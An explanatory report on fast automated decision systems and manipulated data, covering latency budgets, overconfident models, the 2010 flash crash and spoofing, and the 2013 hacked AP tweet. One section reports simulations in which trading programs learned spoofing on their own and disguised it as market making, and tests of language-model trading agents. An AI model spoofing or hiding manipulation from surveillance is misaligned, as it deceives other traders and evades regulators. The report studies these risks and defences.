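# Fast automated decisions and their vulnerability to manipulated data

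## How a fast decision system works and where its data can go wrong

An automated decision system takes in data and acts on it, or recommends an action, with little human involvement in each case. Trading firms use such systems to buy and sell shares, lending platforms to value collateral, vehicle makers to steer and brake, and armed forces to detect missiles and rank targets. They usually do so for speed, because a person would respond too late or could not read all the incoming data. But a system that has to act before anyone can confirm its data will also act on false data, so anyone who can feed it false data gains some control over what it does.

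A feed is a continuing stream of data that a system reads, such as prices, headlines, radar returns or camera frames. The decision deadline is the moment after which a decision is worthless or comes too late to prevent the harm. Latency is the time between data arriving and the system acting on it.

### The stages of a decision

An automated car is a useful example because engineers have published the timing of its parts. Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe Autoware, an open-source driving system. Cameras, laser scanners, satellite positioning and motion sensors each produce readings at their own rate and send them to two chains of software that run side by side. One chain must work out where the car is within 20 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second). The other, which a timer starts every 100 ms, detects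 and tracks objects. A planning program combines the results and chooses a path, and a control program, which runs every 30 ms, turns the path into steering and braking. Yano and Azumi think that designers cannot rule out an occasional missed deadline, so the car also has a fallback emergency stop that runs on duplicated components.

Fast decision systems follow the same general sequence. They sense or receive data, transmit them, combine feeds, and use a model to form a judgement. They may check that judgement or the data behind it before acting. The car uses a camera and brakes, while a trading program reads an exchange's price feed and sends an order. In missile warning and targeting, a person usually checks the judgement before any action.

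False data can enter at nearly any of these points. *Understanding Adversarial AI* (Arif, 2025), an article on the Australian defence site The Forge, lists sensors, communication links, and the points where militaries store and label data. Combining feeds can also cause errors without an attacker. Yano and Azumi note that a laser scan and a camera image do not necessarily describe the same instant. At a motorway speed of about 30 metres a second, two accurate readings taken 100 ms apart show the same vehicle in positions three metres apart.

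### A fixed amount of time

Latencies add up along the slowest path through the system, and the total has to fit:

*t*(sense) + *t*(send) + *t*(combine) + *t*(model) + *t*(check) + *t*(act) ≤ *D*

where *D* is the time between the arrival of the data and the decision deadline. *COLA* (2023), a study of delays in driverless cars, models a car's reaction time in much the same way, as the sum of sensor time, processing time and waiting. The check sits in this sum like any other term. Whatever the other stages use, it cannot have.

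*A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) timed a miniature car on a printed track from image capture to motor command. The median time was 59.5 ms, of which the model took 2.5 ms; sensor readout and the wireless link accounted for most of the delay. In slow cases the total reached 308.1 ms. If the 100 ms limit that engineers often quote for full-size vehicles applied here, the median run would leave about 40 ms for a check and the slow runs would leave no time.

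In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) met the same problem on a full-scale vehicle. They treat a model's computing time as a lower bound on the total delay, so they use it only to rule models out. They also measure the total delay on board, from camera frame to finished plan. They used this measurement to eliminate the two candidate models with the highest benchmark scores, neither of which completed a trip when it had to drive.

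The harm from delay can also rise suddenly. In the simulated drives of *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the car completed at least 91% of routes with up to 100 ms of added delay. Collisions jumped at 150 ms, and at 200 ms the car completed at most 8% of routes. A check that takes 50 ms may therefore do no harm or may ruin the drive, depending on how much delay the other stages have already added. Whether the check is worth waiting for depends on how quickly the decision loses value and how many errors the check would catch.

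### Latency and throughput

Throughput, the number of items a system handles in a given time, is easy to confuse with low latency, but a change that improves one can make the other much worse. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) ran a large language model (LLM, a model trained on text that can read and write it) on a single graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. Total output tripled, but the share of reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. Their setting is an automated laboratory, where a preset action such as rejecting the sample replaces any late answer. An operator who watched only total output would have seen a large improvement while nearly every decision was replaced by the preset action.

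In a separate test with a 2.1-second deadline, Claude Haiku 5.5's late answers were worth about five times as much as its on-time answers. The model was slowest where its reasoning helped most. The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers detected no such deadline effect in a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere. The mechanism probably applies more widely, at least to systems that spend longer on harder cases.

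Fast trading systems have little time to check their data. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) examines more than a year of data from the Chicago futures exchange CME, whose publisher sends at most one packet every 7.5 microseconds (millionths of a second). A receiver that finishes each packet within that interval never builds up a queue, however busy the market. One that takes 32 microseconds falls behind in every burst, and the slowest 1% of its packets take at least four times that long to get through. Maciejewski's own receiver needs a median of about 1 microsecond per update, which leaves roughly six microseconds to check each message before packets start to queue. That is long enough to reject a malformed or absurd price, but far too short to ask anyone whether the price is real.

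High throughput creates a different vulnerability. A system that reads a thousand sources gives an adversary a thousand places to plant manipulated data, and human reviewers have less time for each item as volume grows. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer can spend nearly five minutes on each of 100 items, but less than three seconds on each of 10,000.

Slow systems can also be exposed to manipulated data. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined fifteen trading systems built on language models and found that the most widely used framework, TradingAgents, takes over four minutes to decide. In conventional algorithmic trading, decisions are expected in less than a tenth of a second. Prices go stale during the delay, which comes from model calls, data requests and messages between agents. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes hybrid designs in which a fast policy handles routine decisions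 and passes difficult ones to slower reasoning. This helps against planted data only if the data makes the decision look difficult, because an item that looks routine would stay with the fast policy.

### Kinds of bad data

Manipulated data are data that someone has falsified to change a decision. Corrupted data are wrong by accident, because of a fault, an error or age. False inputs are data of either kind that reach a system while it is making a decision. In training-data poisoning, someone plants false examples in the data from which a model learns, before anyone uses the model.

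The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) makes the same division by time in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion, in which an attacker alters the input to a finished model, happens during deployment. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, since the attacker plants a hidden pattern during training and includes it in the model's input later. The taxonomy excludes failures without an adversary but includes attacks that target the system's time and energy use. These attacks are important here because an attacker who can make a system miss its deadline, so that its fallback runs instead, may not need to deceive it.

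Software cannot tell from a wrong number whether a broken chip or a rival produced it. Comparing readings from two unrelated sensors is good protection against accidental faults, because the sensors rarely fail in the same way at the same moment. The comparison is less effective against an adversary, who chooses the moment, knows or guesses which sources the system compares, and can falsify both.

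Corroboration therefore requires agreement between sources that one party could not have falsified together. Ten websites that copy one report count as a single source, and so do two programs that read the same camera. Arif recommends using independent channels of different kinds, so that an attack on one does not disable the whole system. Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why more processing cannot replace independent sources: no rule that uses a degraded signal can do better than the best rule that uses the original. For example, if cross-traffic is outside the camera's view, further analysis of the image will not reveal it.

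Provenance is a record of where data came from and what has been done to it since. It can expose a forged sender or an edited image, but it cannot show that the data from an authentic sender is correct.

### Why a model can be wrong and confident

Models are often confident even when their data are strange. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this happens in one common family of neural networks when inputs are far enough from the training data. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and, within each region, compute a score for every answer by a straight-line formula. The outermost regions go on forever, and as an input moves further out in almost any direction, one answer's score pulls further ahead of the rest. The last step converts the gaps between scores into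 percentages, so the leading answer approaches 100% in a place where the model has never seen an example. The percentage reflects how far one answer leads the others, not how familiar the input is.

The theorem requires unbounded inputs, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have limits. But Hein and colleagues found that networks were also highly confident on noise images, and they reduced this confidence by training networks to be unsure about noise.

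Tests on more recent models gave similar results. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) gave ten models video, sound and text that all depicted the same thing, such as a barking dog, then replaced the feeds one by one with something else. With two of the three replaced, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, but its average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. With all three replaced, human annotators judged that about 98% of the questions had no supportable answer, but no model declined to answer more than 82% of them. The models relied most on text and rarely checked whether the feeds agreed. Step-by-step reasoning brought most of them closer to human judgement about when to decline, but it also pushed confidence to or near 100% in six of the eight models with usable data. None of these models is current, and newer ones may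 do better.

A model's stated confidence is no more dependable. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model's stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8% and did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), reasoning models' confidence averaged 93.5% and predicted correctness barely better than chance.

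Training can change this. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) trained language models so that their confidence before answering tracks how often they are right given the available evidence. The models' confidence then responded to which evidence was present as well as how much. This is progress on missing evidence, but evidence that someone has designed to look sufficient is a harder case, and good calibration on unmanipulated data does not show that a model can handle it.

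### The scale of deadlines

In the fastest systems, the time available for a decision depends on how quickly competitors act. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, obtained nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015, including the failed attempts that ordinary market data omit. In the typical race to trade on a new price, the winner beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds, and a large company's shares had about one such race a minute. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) puts an exchange's round trip at about 29 microseconds and finds that roughly a quarter of market events follow the previous one too closely to be a reaction to it. It attributes this to several traders responding to the same signal at once. They would presumably respond to a false signal at the same time too.

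*Holistic Heterogeneous Scheduling for Autonomous Applications using Fine-grained, Multi-XPU Abstraction* (2025) gives a limit of 100 ms for a vehicle's decision and estimates that 30 ms of delay reduces avoidance distance on a highway by a metre. In missile warning, the limit is flight time. An intercontinental missile takes around half an hour to arrive, and detection and assessment take up part of that. Targeting has traditionally allowed more time, but Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, describes cycles shrinking from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds.

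| Setting | Typical time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Race between trading firms | 5–10 microseconds | Aquilina and colleagues |
| Algorithmic trading in general | under 0.1 second | *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* |
| Automated driving | about 0.1 second | *Holistic Heterogeneous Scheduling* |
| Human driver's reaction, for comparison | 0.7–1.5 seconds | *COLA* |
| Trading framework built on language models | over 4 minutes | *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* |
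| Missile warning | minutes | flight time of the missile |
| Military targeting | minutes to hours, shrinking | Watson |

When a system decides in less than about a second, roughly the time a human driver takes to react, no person can check the individual decision, so any protection has to be in place beforehand. A person can take part in slower decisions but may have nothing to check them against.

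### Two views of the danger

Watson argues that speed is the decisive danger, because when systems combine data and recommend action at machine pace, small data errors can spread across connected networks before leaders have time to reassess. Arif argues that a human check is among the most effective protections, but that it gives up the speed for which a military bought the system. Both make arguments about war and offer no measurements.

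The other view is that decisions were vulnerable to false information long before they were automated. Armies built decoys and traders spread rumours before either had computers, and people believed them even when they had plenty of time to decide. On this view, automation changes how many decisions one falsehood can affect and how much damage it does before anyone notices, but the underlying vulnerability is the same.

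The effect of more time depends on which view is right. If speed causes the harm, a longer deadline should reduce it even with the same system and data. If deception is the cause, a delay helps only when it brings in something the deceiver does not control, so ten more minutes with the same false feed would change very little.

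## False orders and the stock market crash of 6 May 2010

In a stock or futures market, much of the data that trading programs read consists of other traders' orders. Any trader can add to this data by placing an order, which the exchange passes on to everyone else. Spoofing means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The United States outlawed it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. On 6 May that year, share prices collapsed and recovered within half an hour, and US prosecutors later charged a trader with spoofing on that day.

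### How a false order misleads a trading program

An order book is an exchange's list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. A trader places a limit order by naming a quantity and a price, and the order stays in the book until someone accepts it or the trader cancels it. The highest buying price and the lowest selling price are called the best prices, and the gap between them is the spread. The smallest allowed price step is called a tick.

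Trading programs use these waiting orders to predict the next price move. If many more shares are on offer than buyers want, the price is more likely to fall. A common measure is the imbalance:

*I* = (*B* − *A*) / (*B* + *A*)

where *B* is the quantity waiting on the buying side and *A* the quantity on the selling side. It runs from +1, when there are only buyers, to −1, when there are only sellers.

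Suppose the book is balanced, and a trader who wants to buy cheaply places a false order to sell 1,500 shares at $10.03.

| | Before the false order | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Buy orders at $10.00, $9.99 and $9.98 | 400 + 350 + 250 = 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sell orders at $10.01, $10.02 and $10.03 | 400 + 300 + 300 = 1,000 | 400 + 300 + 1,800 = 2,500 |
| Imbalance over three prices | 0 | −0.43 |
| Imbalance at the best prices only | 0 | 0 |

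A program that counts three price levels now computes heavy selling pressure. In one setting of the simulated market in *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), the other traders lower their prices by two ticks once the imbalance falls below −0.4. Under that rule, the best selling price would fall from $10.01 to $9.99. The trader could buy 400 shares for $8 less and then cancel the large order. Because the gain is so small, a spoofer has to repeat the trick many times and so has good reason to automate it.

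Counting only the orders at the best prices would protect a program from this false order, but not from one placed at the best price, and the program would lose any genuine information deeper in the book. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) describes the spoofer's trade-off. An order close to the best price moves the market more, but someone is more likely to accept it, and the spoofer would then have to complete a large unwanted trade.

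Verifying the source of the data does not help against such an order, because the order is authentic and anyone may trade against it until its owner cancels it. The deception lies in the owner's intention, which the exchange's message does not record. Checking the order against other data is also difficult, because every firm receives the same order book.

The effect of a false order depends on how well imbalance predicts prices in that market. Nandi and colleagues measured this for five shares on the Nasdaq exchange on a single day in June 2012. They compared the imbalance over the top three price levels with the price change in the following second, measured in half-spreads (half the gap between the best buying and selling prices). Each unit of imbalance went with a price change of 0.48 half-spreads for Microsoft and 0.35 for Intel, whose spreads were usually one tick. For Apple, Amazon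 and Google, which had wider spreads, the figure was at most 0.03. A false order should therefore be far more effective in shares like Microsoft and Intel. However, these are correlations in ordinary trading and do not show that a false order would have had the same effect.

### The crash, minute by minute

Two US agencies investigated the crash: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares. Their staffs published a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Much of it concerns the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades on the Chicago exchange CME. The times below are US Eastern, and the two price levels come from CME Group, which owns the exchange.

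| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls by more than 5% |
| 2:45:28 | CME's system pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises, reopening at 1056.75 |
| Next three minutes | The E-mini climbs to 1097 |
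| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities take place at prices at least 60% away from their recent values |

The market was already volatile and buyers were becoming scarce when the fund company began to sell. Its program was set to target 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program's target for the next would be 1,800.

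This rule treats high volume as a sign that the market can absorb more sales, but high volume does not necessarily mean this. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly passed them on to one another. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. If such trading had doubled the volume in the example to 40,000, the program's target would have doubled to 3,600 without any new long-term buyers. A check for manipulated or corrupted data would not have caught the problem, because the volume figure was accurate and the error was in the rule.

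Bad data, or the fear of it, contributed more to the extreme prices of individual shares. Many firms had set their programs to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the risk. According to the joint report, staff had to establish, among other things, whether erroneous data had produced the extreme prices. Some firms then offered to trade less, and a significant number withdrew completely. With few genuine offers left, some orders to sell at any price were matched with placeholder bids of a cent.

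The pauses protected each firm that used them. But when many firms stopped trading at once, their absence made prices worse, which gave other firms a reason to stop. A check that halts trading when a price looks implausible can therefore do harm if the price is real, and the harm falls mostly on others.

### The dispute over causes

The first popular explanation was that someone had mistyped an order for shares of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. People abandoned it because E-mini records showed that the market had already fallen when those shares plunged.

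According to the joint report, the sequence began with the fund company's sale. From 2:32 to 2:45, the company's program sold about 35,000 contracts. In that time, long-term sellers, including the fund company, sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while long-term buyers took only about 50,000. The program thus accounted for up to 44% of that selling, a large share for one participant. It is hard to regard the program as the sole cause, though, because it sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts after the pause, when prices were recovering.

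According to trading records, fast traders in the E-mini behaved on 6 May much as they had on the three previous days, even while the price was falling rapidly. They bought quickly, kept their holdings small and sold again. This pattern was harmless when there were plenty of other buyers, but on 6 May the fast traders soon began to compete with the original sellers for the few buyers who remained, which deepened the fall. The withdrawal of traders was more important in individual shares, where firms had stopped their programs.

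Neither early inquiry attributed the crash to spoofing. CME Group reviewed an hour of trading with more than three million system messages and reported no evidence, at that stage, of improper or illegal activity. According to the New York Times, as quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the joint report attributed the plunge to a single firm's hedging rather than to market manipulation.

Five years later the CFTC, one of the two agencies behind the report, accused the trader Navinder Singh Sarao of manipulation on that day. Sarao lived in the United Kingdom and traded the E-mini through his own company. The complaint by the CFTC (2015) alleged that from June 2009 he had planned and used an automated system, along with large false orders placed by hand, to manipulate the E-mini's price. In announcing the case, the CFTC (2015) claimed that his conduct had contributed to the market conditions that led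 to the crash. It alleged that for over two hours before the crash his program had kept up selling pressure worth close to $200 million.

Sarao fought extradition for a year. On 9 November 2016 he pleaded guilty in Chicago to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud (Greenberg Traurig, 2016). According to the CFTC (2016), in a separate civil settlement he admitted the complaint's allegations and accepted that he had successfully manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days between April 2010 and March 2014, including 6 May 2010. The court ordered him to pay about $38.6 million and permanently banned him from trading (CFTC, 2016).

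The settlement establishes that Sarao placed false orders on the day of the crash. It is much weaker evidence that those orders helped to cause the crash, because no trial tested that claim. According to the CFTC's timeline, he also switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., shortly before the steepest part of the fall. The economists Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later concluded that his spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that a large sale carried out disruptively in that afternoon's conditions was enough to cause it.

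The sale and the fast traders' response seem to explain the timing of the crash and most of its speed. Sarao's orders may have made the market look weaker and discouraged some buyers, but he spoofed on many other days without a crash. Perhaps more worrying, early reviews with access to the exchange's records did not identify him, which suggests that spoofing was hard to recognise even with months to look.

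### Experiments with false orders

A single historical day cannot show what would have happened without the false orders. Experiments can, at the price of working with simplified markets.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained price predictors on real order books from September and October 2019 and then added simulated orders. They used the first hour of trading each day in Ford, General Electric and Nvidia shares. They reduced each snapshot of the order book to the average of the ten best buy prices and ten best sell prices, weighted by the number of shares ordered at each price. Each predictor used 60 seconds of these averages to predict whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

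The team tested a linear model, an ordinary neural network with four hidden layers, and an LSTM, a network designed for sequences. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time on data not used to train them, compared with a third of the time for guessing. That margin is small, but profitable predictors typically beat guessing by only a few percentage points.

In the first attack, an optimisation program searched for small orders that would turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. The ordinary network's accuracy on Ford fell from 36.6% to about 7%. The false orders made up 0.4% of the quantity in the order book, and a trader would have needed about $24,000 on average to back them. Random orders worth over $2 million lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points, so the network withstood accidental noise far better than a much smaller, deliberate disturbance.

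No real trader could carry out this attack, because the search used the victim's model and prices from later in the minute. The second experiment removed both advantages. Goldblum and colleagues used a model of their own and past data to compute one fixed pattern of orders, then applied it to new data and other models. For Ford stock, the pattern changed a correct prediction into the one they wanted in 9.5% to 40.5% of cases, depending on the models, with orders worth about 1% of the order book. The LSTM was the most vulnerable model, although it had been the least vulnerable to the first attack.

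Nvidia was much harder to attack. Even an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the later prices lowered the predictors' scores by only 1.6 to 8.1 points. One share cost about $180, against $9 for Ford, and fewer shares changed hands, so the attacker could change the average only in coarse steps. Trading firms would not choose shares for this reason, but it means the Ford results do not apply to the whole market.

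The experiment also replayed past market data, so other traders never reacted to the false orders, and it did not test whether the attacker would have made money. The predictors were simple and are now old. Still, the second attack produced patterns that resemble spoofing, although nobody had programmed it to do so. A pattern computed on one model also worked on others, so a firm cannot assume that keeping its model secret will protect it.

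Nandi and colleagues tested how other traders react to false orders in ABIDES, a simulated market in which many programs trade with one another. The programs had no explicit instructions for responding to an imbalance. A large displayed order one tick from the best price moved the midpoint between the best prices by about 0.1 half-spreads after one second and 0.5 after five. A display that changed the imbalance more than three times as much had almost the same effect. Moving the order to five ticks away cut the five-second effect to 0.16 half-spreads. In this market, the position of a false order mattered more than its size.

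### Programs that spoof and programs that detect it

A program can learn to spoof even when its owner has not asked it to. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) reviews earlier simulations of this. In one, a trading program that learned by trial and error, with profit as its only goal, discovered spoofing, provided it could place and cancel limit orders. In another, a model that generated orders learned to disguise its spoofing as market making, the legitimate business of offering to buy and sell at the same time.

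Nandi and colleagues gave ordinary trading tasks to agents built on two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in 1,680 simulated sessions. The agents set off misconduct alerts only by trading with themselves, when a new order matched one they had placed earlier. When asked outright to design a spoofing strategy that would escape surveillance, Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds. The tests covered only two models and one such request, and spoofers can work without a language model.

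Spoofing is difficult to detect because honest traders also cancel orders constantly. Market makers, for example, have to withdraw old offers whenever the price changes. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) looks for signs of spoofing across several price levels at once, since false orders often sit deep in the book, where other traders can see them but are unlikely to accept them soon.

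Fabre and Challet take the spoofer's point of view. They trained a small neural network on a million cryptocurrency orders to predict how each new order will change the price over the next second. A formula then compares a trader's expected costs with and without that order, including the risk that someone accepts it. The system marks the order as suspicious if it would have made a small trade on the other side of the order book cheaper.

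They applied this to 88 million Bitcoin orders on the exchange Coinbase. The system flagged about 31% of the 8.6 million large ones as orders that could have helped a spoofer. The data contained no trader identities or proven cases, so the results do not show how many of the flagged orders were spoofing, and nobody can calculate a false alarm rate from them. The flagged orders came before larger price moves, but this is partly circular, since the model selects orders that it predicts will move the price.

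The method is impressively quick, taking less than 100 microseconds per order in a programming language that is not especially fast. That would suit an exchange or a regulator watching trades as they happen. It is too slow for the fastest trading programs, which have only about seven microseconds per message to keep up with the CME feed.

Attempts to detect manipulation can also flag honest traders. Nandi and colleagues found that automated search could produce order patterns that fixed surveillance rules missed. A detector that learned from examples caught all 2,400 test sessions with such patterns, but flagged 15% of the sessions of a large, honest market maker. That might be tolerable when an investigator reviews the alerts later, but an exchange that blocked orders on the same evidence would drive away the traders who keep the market supplied with genuine offers. Checking a firm's own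 orders before they reached the market also reduced Sonnet's completed market-making trades by about 15%.

### Trading halts and price bands

A trading halt stops the market when prices move too far, whether the cause is a large sale, a false order or a false news report, so it requires no judgement about which orders are false. The CFTC explained in testimony soon after the crash that CME's system monitors stop orders, instructions to trade automatically once the price reaches a set level. A sale triggered by one stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. When the system detects that a chain of stop orders could move the market beyond a set amount, it pauses trading for five to ten seconds.

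The E-mini reached its low at the moment of the pause and rose as soon as trading resumed, which is the best evidence in favour of halts. The five-second pause gave traders time to enter new buy orders while no further sales could take place, but it was far too short for anyone to find out why prices had fallen. The pause still helped, which fits well with the view that speed was the main danger in this crash.

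This is only one case, and the price might have turned without the pause. CME credited its own system in a reply to the joint report (the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010, reproduced the reply), but it had an interest in doing so. It also asked for uniform price limits across futures and shares. The events of that afternoon support this request, because trading in individual shares continued during the futures pause and some of the most absurd prices came after it. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) also argued that stopping futures trading would have broken the normal link between futures and share prices.

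In June 2010 the SEC approved trading halts for individual shares. As CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) described, all US exchanges had to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The first halt came within days, in shares of the Washington Post Company, when erroneous trades that the exchange later cancelled triggered the rule just as a real price move would have.

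Under price bands, exchanges refuse any trade outside a range around the recent average price, rather than stopping the market after an extreme trade. They pause trading only if the price stays at the edge of the range. US exchanges began to introduce price bands in 2013. Comparing a price with two limits takes almost no time, so the bands hardly slow normal trading. They would have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010, but they offer little protection against ordinary spoofing, which can be profitable with price moves of a tick or two.

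Bands also have a mixed record in a crisis. On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall at the opening, they triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses in fewer than 500 US shares and funds. Many were funds that hold a basket of shares, and traders had trouble working out what a fund was worth when they could not trade some of those shares. The pauses probably prolonged some of the wrong prices they were meant to prevent.

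A trading halt can speed up the price fall that triggers it. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended the rule. One likely reason for the falls is that traders rushed to sell before a halt could stop them, although prices might have fallen steeply without the rule. Anyone able to push prices to the limit could also use a halt deliberately to stop everyone else from trading.

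### Deliberate delays and batch auctions

The five-second pause was at least half a million times longer than the few microseconds by which trading firms typically win a race. Some exchanges instead slow every order slightly. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, using a long coil of optical fibre. During the delay, it reads prices from other exchanges and updates certain waiting orders, so that faster traders cannot exploit outdated prices.

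This protects slower traders from losing those races, and the delay is too short for an ordinary investor to notice. It does little about spoofing, because a false order passes through the delay like any other and can then stay in the book for seconds. An exchange could use the 350 microseconds to run a detector such as the one by Fabre and Challet, which would finish well within that time, but it would then have to decide what to do with the many large orders the detector flags.

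Delays have a discouraging record elsewhere. NYSE American adopted a 350-microsecond delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later. The Canadian exchange Alpha introduced a delay of a few milliseconds that some traders could avoid, and trading became more expensive in the rest of the market. Traders who avoided the delay could cancel their offers before slower orders arrived, so the choice of whom to delay matters a good deal.

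Frequent batch auctions would change the market more thoroughly. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. Being a few microseconds faster would rarely matter, because early and late orders in the interval would count equally. Aquilina and colleagues measured the races on the London Stock Exchange and estimated that eliminating them would reduce the cost of trading against waiting orders by about 17%.

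That figure is an estimate of what ending the races would save, not a result from a market that had adopted the auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every few seconds for years but switched to continuous trading in 2020 to make trading faster and more like that of other large markets. An exchange that is alone in adopting auctions may lose business to rivals that trade continuously, and a trader who needs to buy in one market and sell in another at the same moment has to accept the risk of waiting.

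Auctions would make spoofing harder if the exchange kept new orders hidden until each auction was over. An order would then have to go through at least one auction before it was displayed, so a spoofer could no longer display an order and withdraw it before anyone could trade against it. A false order close to the market price could easily be filled in that auction. One placed further away would be less likely to be filled, but it would also have less influence on the price.

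## The false Associated Press tweet of April 2013

Like a false order, a false news report can mislead traders, but it comes from outside the market's own data and whoever plants it does not need to trade. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a large US news agency, and falsely reported explosions at the White House. US share prices fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes.

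### The event, minute by minute

The hackers probably needed only a stolen password. The Conversation's *Why the AP hack is likely to happen again* explains that Twitter was only beginning to introduce logins that also require a code from a second device. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) describes earlier phishing attempts on AP's network, meaning messages designed to trick staff into revealing their login details.

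*Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) gives the most exact times for the tweet and the first denials. *Associated Press Twitter Account Hack Sends Dow Plunging Briefly* (CBS New York, 2013) gives levels for the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies. The time of the official correction comes from the Associated Press (2013). All times are US Eastern.

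| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:07 p.m. | The Dow stands at 14,698 |
| 1:07:50 | The hijacked account reports two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Barack Obama |
| 1:10 | The Dow stands at 14,555, down 143 points |
| 1:10:02 | An AP reporter tweets that hackers have taken over the account |
| 1:10:06 | A correspondent inside the White House tweets that the account seems hacked |
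| 1:12 | AP issues an official correction |
| By 1:18 | The Dow has recovered |

Other markets moved too. A fund on the Toronto Stock Exchange that tracks the S&P 500 fell by 0.95% in just over two minutes. In Chicago, E-mini futures dropped from 1573 to 1557 and returned to 1573 within five minutes, as an executive of the exchange there told regulators a week later at the CFTC's *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2013). Oil prices and the yield on US government bonds also dipped briefly.

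Newsday (2013) cites Reuters data putting the S&P 500 companies' loss in value at $136.5 billion, while WatersTechnology's *Post ‘Hash Crash,’ Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues* gives $121 billion. These figures apply the price drop to every existing share. Only a small fraction of those shares were traded in those few minutes, so actual losses were far smaller.

Prices began to recover at about the time of the two reporters' tweets, roughly two minutes before AP's official correction. One reporter worked for AP and the other was in the building that had supposedly exploded, so each had information from a source the hackers did not control.

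The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported the Syrian government, claimed responsibility. US prosecutors later charged two alleged members, both of whom were still at large when The Washington Times (2018) reported their indictment.

### How programs read the news

By 2013, trading programs had been reading news for years. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) describes services from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters that tagged the words in an article and scored each for how good or bad it was. A program added up the scores to judge whether the news was good or bad for a company or the whole market. These programs matched words, unlike the language-model agents that read news today.

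A simple program of this kind could calculate

score = *w* × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)

where each *s* is the score of one word and *w* is the program's trust in the source. Suppose "explosions" scores −3 and "injured" −2, the program trusts AP fully (*w* = 1) and ignores unknown accounts (*w* = 0), and it sells whenever the total is −4 or lower. The false report scores −5 if it comes from AP, so the program sells. The same words from a stranger score 0, and it does nothing. The numbers are invented, but Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, describes programs built on this principle, which looked for combinations such as "explosion" and "White House" from sources they treated as legitimate. A programmer told Rogow that any computer science student could write one in less than a day.

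Such a program relies on the source instead of checking the claim. This works as long as only AP can post from AP's account. Once the hackers had the password, their message received the trust that AP had earned, and checking where it came from would not have exposed it, because it did come from AP's account. A careful human reader had slightly more evidence, since AP would not normally have capitalised "Explosions" or used the president's first name in that way, as The Conversation points out.

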